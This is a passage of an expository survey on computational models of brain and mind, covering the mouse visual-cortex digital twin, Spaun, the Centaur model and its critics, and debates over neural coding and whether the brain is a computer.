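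In 2020, Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested whether models that predict well also capture the underlying mechanism, using artificial data from a system whose workings they knew. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), the flexible models that predicted new data best were sometimes the furthest from the real system, because they had features that the system lacked. Engel and Genkin then fitted models to separate samples of the data and kept only the features that all the models shared, since real features, unlike noise, recur across samples. This method recovered the right system, but it would not remove an error that every model makes for the same reason, such as a reliance on texture in photographs.

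Wang and colleagues built two versions of the mouse twin's core, one of which used an attention mechanism like those in language models. When trained on all the data, the two versions predicted the neurons' responses about equally well. At most one of them could resemble the way the cortex does the computation, and the recordings do not favour either. Ding and colleagues, who used the version with attention, write that they treat the model "as a black box".

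The twin can predict responses to stimuli it was not trained on, but it cannot predict what happens when part of the tissue stops working. Each of its neurons is a separate readout from the shared core, and no neuron sends signals to any other, so deleting one leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged. In the mouse, silencing a neuron changes the activity of the cells it connects to. The fly visual model is better suited to predicting such effects because its units represent real cell types, connected according to the fly's real wiring.

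The digital twin has been a good instrument for discoveries about the cortex, though nobody has learned from it how the cortex produces a response. Researchers have used it to learn what tens of thousands of neurons respond to, in far more detail than experiments on the animals alone could have provided in the time available. They have also used that description to find a rule about which neurons connect, which they could not have found by studying the wiring alone.

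A model of the mechanism would need to simulate how neurons act on one another, using the MICrONS map to limit which connections are possible. Researchers could then silence a type of cell in the model and do the same with optogenetics in another mouse.

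## Spaun and Centaur, two models that perform psychological tasks

In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began modelling human thought with programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by following rules. They compared the programs' steps with what people said while solving similar puzzles aloud. A typical rule is "if the digits in a column add up to more than nine, carry a one". Researchers later combined such rules with a memory, a way of choosing among rules and a way of learning new ones, and called the result a cognitive architecture. The best known are Soar, by Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and John Anderson's ACT-R. One architecture is supposed to handle many tasks, with only its knowledge changing from task to task, and in 1990 Newell argued that psychology needed "unified theories" of this kind. The early architectures described thought at Marr's level of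 procedure and mostly left out the neurons. Spaun, from 2012, also aims to handle many tasks but is built from simulated neurons. Centaur, from 2025, has no such rules and no built-in theory of how people think.

### How Spaun represents a quantity

Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, a fixed eye and a simulated arm. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012) pointed out that other simulations had up to 100 billion neurons but had not shown how their activity could produce a variety of behaviour.

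In Spaun, groups of neurons represent quantities. For example, two neurons could represent a number x between −1 and 1. The first fires 100x spikes per second when x is positive and is otherwise silent. The second fires −100x spikes per second when x is negative and is otherwise silent. If x is −0.5, their rates are 0 and 50. Multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then adding the results, recovers −0.5. If both multipliers are 0.01, the same spikes give 0.5, the absolute value of x.

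The multipliers correspond to the strengths of the connections to the next group of neurons, so a modeller can set those strengths to determine what that group computes. Two neurons allow only very simple calculations, but a large group with varied thresholds can approximate almost any smooth function. A computer can find the best multipliers with the same kind of fit that vision researchers use in their encoding models.

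Spaun's groups of neurons mostly represent vectors, which are lists of numbers. The visual part reduces an image of 784 pixels to a much shorter vector that represents the digit in it. Eliasmith calls such compressed vectors semantic pointers.

To remember a list, Spaun must record each digit's position. It combines each digit's vector with a vector for its position, using an operation called circular convolution, and adds the results together. In a toy version with four numbers per vector, suppose TWO is (1, 1, −1, 1) and SEVEN is (1, −1, −1, 1). Moving a digit's numbers one step to the right, with the last number going to the front, ties it to the first position, and moving them two steps ties it to the second. Each of these shifts is a circular convolution with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

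- The list "2, 7" becomes (1, 1, 1, −1) + (−1, 1, 1, −1) = (0, 2, 2, −2).
- To recall the first digit, move the total one step back, which gives (2, 2, −2, 0). Multiply this by each known digit, entry by entry, and add. TWO scores 6 and SEVEN scores 2, so the answer is two.
- To recall the second digit, move the total two steps back, which gives (2, −2, 0, 2). SEVEN now scores 6 and TWO scores 2.

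The recovered vector is never an exact copy, because the other digits are mixed into it. Each extra digit adds noise, so longer lists produce more mistakes even though nobody programmed a limit on their length.

### Eight tasks and the comparison with people

Spaun receives one character at a time, for 150 milliseconds each, and draws its answer with its simulated arm. The letter A and a number specify the task. The model stays the same across tasks.

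| Task | What Spaun sees | What it should draw |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A handwritten digit | The digit in the same handwriting |
| Recognition | A handwritten digit | The digit in its own standard handwriting |
| Learning from reward | Whether its last choice among three options paid off | The option that pays best, as the odds change |
| Memory | A list of digits | The list |
| Counting | A starting number and a number of steps | The sum |
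| Answering questions | A list and a question | The digit at a given position, or the position of a given digit |
| Finding a pattern | Examples such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 | The answer for 0 0 1 4 |
| Reasoning | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 5 |

Spaun includes a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. This model controls which parts of Spaun exchange information. In the memory task, it routes each digit into storage. When a question mark appears, it routes the stored total to the parts that decode it and move the arm.

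Each copy of Spaun had neurons with randomly chosen properties, so a set of copies could stand for a set of people. Like people, the copies remembered the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals from 40 copies. If the model were exactly right and the human averages contained no error, about 21 should have. In the counting task, Spaun's reaction times and their variability changed with the number of steps much as people's do.

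On the reasoning task, Spaun had an adjusted success rate of 88 percent, compared with 89 percent for people on similar problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. But only 5 of the test's 36 problems were of this kind. Spaun recognised 94 percent of new handwritten digits, while people recognise about 98 percent.

Eliasmith and colleagues report that four settings govern the timing of all these responses, and that they took each from measurements of how long real neurotransmitters act. The match with human reaction times is good evidence for the model because nobody adjusted it to fit those times.

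### What the designers supplied

Spaun's success on the tasks themselves is less informative, because the team designed it to do them. They decided what each part should compute, assigned each part to a brain area on the basis of published evidence, and specified the conditions under which the basal ganglia should switch from one operation to another. These conditions work much like Newell's rules. Software then calculated the connection strengths. The team says a biologically plausible learning rule could have found the same strengths more slowly. The reward task is the only one in which the strengths change while the model runs.

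Spaun cannot learn a completely new task. It recognises only the digits from 0 to 9 and a few symbols, cannot move its eye, and lacks many brain areas. Spaun shows that one set of neural mechanisms could produce eight kinds of behaviour, but a brain might produce them in another way.

In *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*, Stewart and Eliasmith (2014) described the theory and software behind Spaun so that others could build similar models. They wrote that Spaun was still the only brain model able to perform cognitive tasks. In 2016 Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo replaced some of its neurons with compartmental models, and it performed the tasks about as well as before. They then simulated the effects of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, on the model's behaviour. For a 2018 doctoral thesis, Choo enlarged Spaun to 6.6 million neurons and enabled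 it to follow simple instructions for new tasks.

### Centaur and ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took nearly the opposite approach. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain English to create Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions, then every event in one person's session, such as which slot machine they chose and how many points they received.

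They used these transcripts to train Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Training kept the original model fixed and adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. The training objective counted only the words that recorded a person's response, so the model learned to predict choices and not to write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

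The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to a typical probability of 64 percent for the person's choice. Llama without the training scored 0.58 (56 percent), and specialised cognitive models scored 0.56 (57 percent). These included prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh risky gains and losses. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had built one.

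The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit these models to one person and then predict that person's later choices. Here the models had to predict people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could pick up each new person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript.

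### New tasks, reaction times and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines (the training data had two, or more than three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
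| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first three results are impressive, but the fourth is weak. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which offers five answers to each question. If the experiment kept all five, guessing at random would score ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Training improved Llama's predictions but may not have made them better than chance. Centaur did well on six further experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

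Centaur also helped predict how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose. A statistical model that used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to measure this uncertainty explained 87 percent of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 77 percent using the cognitive models' probabilities.

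The team also fitted an encoding model from the activity inside Centaur to brain scans of 94 people doing a version of the spaceship task. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer, and much better than a conventional cognitive model did. In a second data set, from five people who read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner, training raised the correlation between prediction and scan by only 0.007, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The sentences were unrelated to the experiments in Psych-101, so the team mainly wanted to check that training had done no damage. As with the vision networks, predicting brain scans well does not show that Centaur works as the brain does.

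### Taking away the instructions

Some critics suspected that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. People's choices depend partly on their previous ones. Suppose someone repeats their last choice 80 percent of the time. A model that uses only this pattern scores −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50, better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56. Xie and Zhu reported in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such dependencies. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the researchers gave it no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the history of choices was removed.

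In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, people learn which kinds of tree grow well in each of two gardens.

- Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to answer "J" every time, it again beat them on all four, so it was clearly ignoring the order.
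- With everything removed except the keys that the person had pressed, it beat them on two of the four.

Centaur always did worse than with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The last result supports them best, because a string of key presses contains nothing about trees or gardens. The other two are more ambiguous. Even without instructions, a transcript records what each tree looked like and how many points the person got or missed, which is enough to work out the task. The order to answer "J" also came before a record of a person who often pressed other keys. Centaur is meant to predict that person's choices, so following the order would have made its predictions bad. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre,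 said that the study does not refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

### Centaur as a synthetic participant

Binz and colleagues also proposed using Centaur in place of people when planning an experiment. To do this, Centaur has to generate whole sessions by itself, adding each of its choices to the history it uses to make the next one. In the prediction tests, that history always contained the person's actual choices.

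The difference matters in a reversal task. One slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, since people rarely switch. But when the model plays the task itself, it keeps choosing the first machine long after the odds have changed.

Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama played more like the simple learning model that had produced the test data. Using that model instead of people makes the comparison with human behavior less direct, although people are known to switch within several rounds.

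Researchers also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as matching them by colour, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

The two teams disagree about the horizon task, in which people explore an uncertain slot machine more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar score, 54.1 points on average against 52.8. They counted scores as equivalent if they differed by less than 3 points, about one standard deviation. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur made the best available choice in each round, and found neither the effect of the horizon nor the improvement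 over time seen in people. A player can match people's total score while exploring at the wrong times, which would explain part of the disagreement, but the results on exploration are harder to reconcile.

Namazova and colleagues did not object to Centaur's lack of a theory. They compared an ideal synthetic participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, but said Centaur was not yet reliable enough to be used as a synthetic participant.

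Researchers have used it this way anyway. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a cycle in which software designs experiments, a simulator such as Centaur supplies the behaviour and other software writes theories to explain it, with regular checks against human data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tries out part of such a cycle. Its software agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Centaur simulated 25 participants in each of fifty experiments on choosing between two options. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten held-out human experiments, and they claim in their subtitle that theories from simulated data "can generalize to humans". This is a better use of Centaur than replacing people altogether, because a theory that fits only Centaur's quirks should fail on the human experiments.

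### A model without a theory

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had used the digital clock comparison to criticize vision networks, made a similar complaint about Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but object that the tests were not severe, that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind, and that even a model that behaved like a person would not explain how people think.

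The second objection is easy to check. Bowers's group found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to a passage quoted in *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it also had superhuman reaction times. Psych-101 includes tests of digit memory, and Centaur predicts people's answers in them better than a cognitive model does. But a language model can look back at every word of its input, so nothing limits it to seven digits on a longer list. Spaun's recall gets worse as lists get longer because of how it stores them, so its mistakes can help explain human ones.

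Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told *The New York Times* (Zimmer 2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring". Russ Poldrack of Stanford was more impressed and called Centaur the first model that can do all these types of task "in a way that's just like a human subject". Centaur's recall of 256 digits counts against that description.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* anticipates part of this criticism. It describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step and demonstrates how Centaur could help. In an experiment on choosing between two products with four expert ratings each, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers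 turned this rule into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. Centaur scored lower, at 72.5, so the rule had missed a pattern.

They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When they replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, which is as good as Centaur's, and anyone can read the resulting model. They used Centaur to find how much of the behaviour was predictable, and the explanation came from people.

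This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless for theory, but it covers only one experiment, and even on this account the theory is not in Centaur. Live Science asked the authors about Liu and Ding's results and had received no response when it published. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the training data may account for some of Centaur's apparent success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur with valuable contributions, including the data set and removing much of the work of designing a model, which critics like Guest see as the point of cognitive science.

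### Whether learning from data can ever be enough

Iris van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues had already made a much more general argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claimed to prove that in practice no one can produce human-like cognition by learning from data.

Their proof imagines an engineer with an ideal learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as the method has time to use. The examples come from a distribution D of situations paired with behaviour. The method must produce a program A that meets a low standard:

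Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n symbols, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, but the method has to find the program in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

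Van Rooij and her colleagues then used a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Suppose some data come with a guarantee that either a short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. Telling which is true is NP-hard, meaning a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The engineer's method would answer the question quickly, since one could train a program on the data and check whether it beats chance. If computer scientists are right about those problems, the engineer's method cannot exist.

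Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The introduction to the proof is about human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. It therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, including ones built to be as hard as possible. No known method can learn data scrambled by a good cipher, yet language models predict ordinary English very well. Human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the hardest of these distributions, but that would need a separate proof.

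Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a mathematically precise definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, and that these preferences may happen to suit human data. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

His objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human cognition. Centaur's above-chance results on most of its tests could not have done so, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, which no single system can show. Van Rooij and her colleagues also warned against treating a system that imitates people as an explanation of how people think. That warning does not depend on the theorem, and Centaur's recall of 256 digits is a good reason to take it seriously.

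## The dispute over whether neurons carry a code and the brain is a computer

Almost every model described so far treats a neuron's firing as a signal that stands for something, such as the angle of an edge or the taste of sugar. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think this misdescribes nervous tissue in a way that better data will not correct. Much of the dispute is over the words "code" and "computer".

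The neuroscientist Romain Brette's *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) makes the best-known case against describing neurons as carrying a code. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with 27 commentaries. Brette objects to the conclusions researchers draw when they say that neurons "encode" things, not to modelling itself. He co-created Brian, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons.

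### From a correspondence to a code

The usual evidence that a neuron encodes the angle of an edge is its tuning curve, which relates its spike count to the angle. Brette accepts that this correspondence is real, but only the experimenter can see both the edge and the spikes.

He then argues that the correspondence changes with context. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond differently when the animal is doing a different task. The correspondence holds only for the images and task the experimenter chose, and those cannot be determined from the spike count.

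A neural code raises the question of who could read it. In a blog post in *Neural coding*, Brette imagines someone a few centuries ago who receives a papyrus covered in hieroglyphs. The papyrus tells them almost nothing without the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Egyptian and Greek. An experimenter has the equivalent of the Rosetta Stone, having chosen the edges, but the rest of the brain receives only spikes. A theorist could propose that a later brain area decodes the spikes, but that area would already have to know what they stand for, which is the knowledge the theory was supposed to explain. Philosophers call such an imagined reader a homunculus, a little man in the head.

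Brette's last point is that spikes do not behave like messages, which can wait to be read and are not changed by reading. A spike changes the voltage of other cells within milliseconds, those cells may act back on the first one, and the animal's movements change what its eyes see next. The experimenter calculates the spike count afterwards, so the count cannot cause any of these effects. Brette concludes that the coding metaphor "cannot provide a valid basis for theories of brain function".

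### A neuron that responds to both angle and contrast

Suppose a neuron responds most to vertical edges and also fires more when the contrast is higher, as many neurons in V1 do. In one second it produces this many spikes:

| | Vertical edge | 45-degree edge | Horizontal edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| High contrast | 40 | 20 | 0 |

An experimenter who uses only low contrast will report that 20 spikes mean a vertical edge, while one who uses only high contrast will report that they mean a 45-degree edge. Each is right about their own experiment, but the 20 spikes that a cell receives do not determine which edge the animal is looking at.

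*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron's sensitivity to a feature as the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the neuron's response removes. With three equally likely angles, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the contrast never changes, the spike count removes all of it, so the sensitivity is 1. If both contrasts are equally likely, a third of the edges produce 20 spikes and leave two possible angles, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is then a third of a bit, which lowers the sensitivity to (1.58 − 0.33) / 1.58, or 0.79.

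They also define specificity as the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. It falls from 1 to 0.65 because contrast now causes some of the variation.

Adding a second neuron solves this problem. If it prefers horizontal edges and otherwise behaves like the first, the first neuron's share of their combined spikes is 1 for a vertical edge, a half for a 45-degree edge and 0 for a horizontal one, at either contrast. In another blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, Brette accepts that the joint activity of a set of neurons may make more sense as a code than a single spike count, but he thinks a deeper problem remains because a reader would still need a key to interpret the pair of numbers. The pair could also be ambiguous if the image contained two edges.

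### Signals without a reader

Several commentators agree that nobody in the head reads the spikes but do not think this rules out a code. Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, finds it "harmless" to call activity along the sensory pathways a code. He challenges Brette to name a substantial ability, even one as simple as detecting the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears, that researchers cannot explain if they insist on using the word "code".

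Harnad has a good point. A muscle cell contracts at the right moment without interpreting the spikes it receives, because of how the nervous system connects to it. Evolution and learning can produce connections that make a cell respond usefully to 20 spikes, and no part of the brain has to look up what they mean.

A researcher then has to show both that the information is present and that the brain uses it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) point out that experimenters can test whether the brain uses it by perturbing neural activity. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this with monkeys trained to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers electrically stimulated cells that respond to one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. The experimenters' description of those cells therefore matched something the monkeys' brains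 relied on.

Pohl and colleagues make this their fourth condition for saying that a neural response represents a feature, after sensitivity, specificity and invariance to other features. Birch and Smortchkova (2019) also want neuroscientists to replace casual talk of coding with demanding conditions that separate representing a property from merely detecting it. These proposals drop the loose usage that Brette criticized but keep the idea of representation.

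### The parking lot and the gears

In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) accepts that neural activity causes behaviour but denies that "neuron X causes behaviour B" is the right kind of explanation. He gives the example of a parking lot with ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early always find a space, and anyone who starts coming earlier will find one too. Observation and intervention both suggest that people fail to find a space because they arrive late. But if everybody came earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park.

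This is a serious warning about perturbation experiments, because activating one neuron at a time can give a correct answer for each neuron and still mislead researchers about the whole circuit. The example does not count against perturbation in general, since an experimenter who changed everyone's arrival time would soon discover the shortage of spaces. Brette advises building a model of the whole system that fits all the measurements, as the fly and worm modellers are trying to do.

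Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend explaining a system through the functions of its parts. Biologists, for example, say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even though the organism has goals of its own. Barack and Jaegle add that a system with loops can consist of one-way relations between pairs of elements, and that engineers routinely approximate such systems step by step.

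Brette answers with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three lock, because if the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise, so the first and third push against each other where they meet. He concludes that studying the gears in pairs does not explain the system.

But the explanation just given used only the layout of the gears and the rule that touching gears turn in opposite directions. Brette is right that the rule is not enough without the layout, but, as Barack and Jaegle argue, a researcher who has both can work out what the whole system will do. A connectome is an attempt to supply the layout for a brain.

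### A bureaucracy in the head

Brette rejects what he calls "the bureaucratic model of the brain". In this model, one official looks at an image and fills in a form marked "orientation". Another official later reads the form, applies a rule and fills in a second form. Reading the form doesn't change it, and none of the officials knows what to do with an image that contains no edge.

The description does not fit the simulated fly brain of Shiu and colleagues, where the cells that receive a spike can act back on the sender. It fits the digital twin of mouse visual cortex much better, because the twin's neurons do not affect one another.

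Brette's best example of harm from the idea of a neural code comes from research on hearing. Animals locate high-pitched sounds largely by the difference in loudness between the two ears. For decades neuroscientists believed that cells in the lateral superior olive, part of the brainstem, encoded this difference in their firing rate. In 2018 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and Philip Smith reported that earlier researchers had mostly been recording the wrong cells. The principal neurons, which send signals onward, fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. Better recordings corrected the mistake, and any appealing theory can make researchers careless, but the idea that these cells had to encode the difference as a number made the wrong recordings easier to accept.

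The psychologist Randy Gallistel took the opposite side. An animal that wants to fly on a compass course of 120 degrees when the sun is at 90 degrees must keep the sun 30 degrees to one side. Gallistel infers that its brain subtracts one angle from the other and must therefore encode both. Brette replies that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts as if it subtracted. McCulloch and Pitts raised this problem when they wrote that many nets can produce the same behaviour.

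Later work on flies supports Gallistel's kind of explanation, though for a different animal and task. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires, Gaby Maimon and colleagues reported that one group of cells in the fly's brain signals the direction the fly is trying to go, and that another group combines this signal with one from the internal compass to steer. When they stimulated the first group, flies turned towards the direction the researchers had chosen. Nobody could have established this from behaviour alone, so Brette's criticism of the inference still holds, but the fly's brain does contain something close to the two angles.

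Gauthier and colleagues (2019) defend coding on broader grounds in *From mental representations to neural codes*. They argue that representation and computation are the best available tools for explaining intelligent behaviour, provided that both behavioural and neural data constrain the theories.

Some AI researchers partly agreed with Brette. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) noted that their colleagues at DeepMind had built AlphaGo, a program that beat champions at the board game Go, by specifying its goals, planning and way of learning, but not what its internal units should represent. They advised neuroscientists to look for similar principles of learning and control. Their experience shows that engineers can do without a theory of codes, though a finished network or a brain may still contain codes.

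### Whether the brain is literally a computer

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, one of the DeepMind commentators, tried to settle the argument over whether the brain is a computer by separating two meanings of "computer". Most people mean a machine like a laptop, which handles instructions in sequence and keeps its memory separate from its processor. Richards and Lillicrap agreed with critics that brains do not work like that. Computer scientists mean "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function", where a computable function is one that some step-by-step procedure can work out.

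Richards and Lillicrap argue that the brain meets this definition literally. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand. Neural circuits can probably also do whatever artificial neural networks can, and mathematicians have proved that such networks, if large enough, can compute any computable function. A thrown ball does not meet the definition, because it can only follow its own path.

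Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replied that the definition obscures the essential feature of a computer, that someone can program it. He imagines an endless pile of electronic components. For any computable function, an engineer could in theory assemble some of them into a circuit that computes it, yet the pile is not a computer. To make it one, the engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit from instructions. Similarly, a network of neurons might compute any function if someone rewired it in the right way, but a cat cannot rewire itself to play chess.

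The pile defeats the argument from artificial networks but not the argument from pencil and paper, because a literate adult can follow a new list of instructions without being rewired by an engineer. In 2022 Brette accepted that an educated person might "literally and trivially" be a computer in this sense. Brette (2026), in an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory*, says that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer, because neither is programmable. His earlier view is more convincing. But only some people, and no worms, flies or mice, can follow written instructions, so we can learn very little about nervous tissue from that ability.

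### What depends on the definition

Whether the brain is called a computer matters less than either side's tone suggests, because a program can simulate something that is not a computer. Astronomers simulate the solar system without thinking that the planets follow a program. Likewise, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation describes how a voltage changes, and *Brains as Computers* makes the same point about the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the 1952 equations for how ion channels produce a spike. Anyone who accepts such equations can build a whole-brain simulation without believing that the brain computes anything.

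The dispute matters for one practical question, whether a brain has software that one could copy without its hardware. The Atari microprocessor had such software, because its games came on cartridges. Engineers build computers so that the physical parts do not interfere with the program. Brette, following the computational neuroscientist Tony Bell, argues that brains have no division between software and hardware, because activity, learning and chemistry continually alter the physical parts.

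If Brette is right, a modeller cannot assume that Marr's levels are independent, and Kurzweil's plan to replace each region with a program that does the same job becomes much riskier. The evidence from neuromodulation and from the astrocytes that weaken synapses supports Brette, but some regions may still have separable functions. Researchers have to check this region by region, and calling the brain a computer does not help them. Marr himself thought it "misleading" to call the brain a computer without qualification.

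### Nicolelis and the uncomputable brain

Brette denies that the brain is a computer but accepts that computers can simulate parts of it. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, known for connecting monkeys' brains to robotic arms, denies that any computer could adequately simulate a whole brain. In 2013 he argued that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, and he compared the brain to the stock market. He developed this argument with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015).

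A rule that a computer follows easily can produce unpredictable behaviour. One such rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.400, the tenth result is 0.298, but starting from 0.401, it is 0.997. A rough measurement of the starting number is therefore not enough to forecast the tenth result. A simulated brain might similarly drift away from the original within seconds, but two runs of the real brain would also diverge if their noise differed slightly. A model therefore only has to behave in a way that the real brain might have behaved.

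Nicolelis and Cicurel also argue that the brain is partly an analogue device, in which electromagnetic fields produced by many neurons influence the neurons in turn. Such fields exist, and experiments on brain slices have shown that weak ones can shift the timing of spikes. If they matter much, a point-neuron model leaves out something important. But physicists have equations for electromagnetic fields, and computers routinely solve them approximately. An exact analogue value would need infinitely many digits, but random fluctuations in the brain obscure all but the first few. Including the fields would add computation to a brain simulation without making the simulation impossible.

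One mathematical argument against the brain being a computer relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem shows that any consistent set of rules capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Human mathematicians seem able to see that the statement is true, and if so, people do something that no set of rules can. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that people know only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and the rules can prove that too. Nobody could be sure that the rules of a system as complicated as a brain are consistent.

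Nicolelis could still be right that brains use some process that computers cannot approximate, but he has not identified one. He makes a much stronger case that accurate simulation will be hard.

### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle objected that computation is too easy to find. He argued in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because the wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's steps. If anything complicated enough runs any program, then "the brain runs a program" is not a discovery about brains. Searle concluded that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

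In 1996, David Chalmers and Jack Copeland gave the standard reply to the argument that a wall computes if someone labels its states suitably. They argued that to run a program, a system must have parts that would have behaved correctly had the inputs been different. Suppose someone labels the wall's state at noon "both inputs are 1" and its state a second later "the output is 1", and concludes that the wall is an AND gate. A real AND gate would have output 0 if one input had been 0. Nobody can say what the wall would have done, because none of its states counts as that input until someone invents another label. A neuron that needs two active synapses to fire meets the requirement, and an experimenter can check this by silencing one of the inputs.

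This answers Searle's wall example, but part of his point still holds. If silence stands for 1 and firing for 0, the same neuron outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an OR gate. The cell behaves the same way physically under both labelings, so its physics alone does not determine which function it computes. To choose between the two functions, a researcher has to look at what the rest of the brain does with the spikes, so the test of use matters as much for computation as for codes.

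### Chirimuuta and the simplified brain

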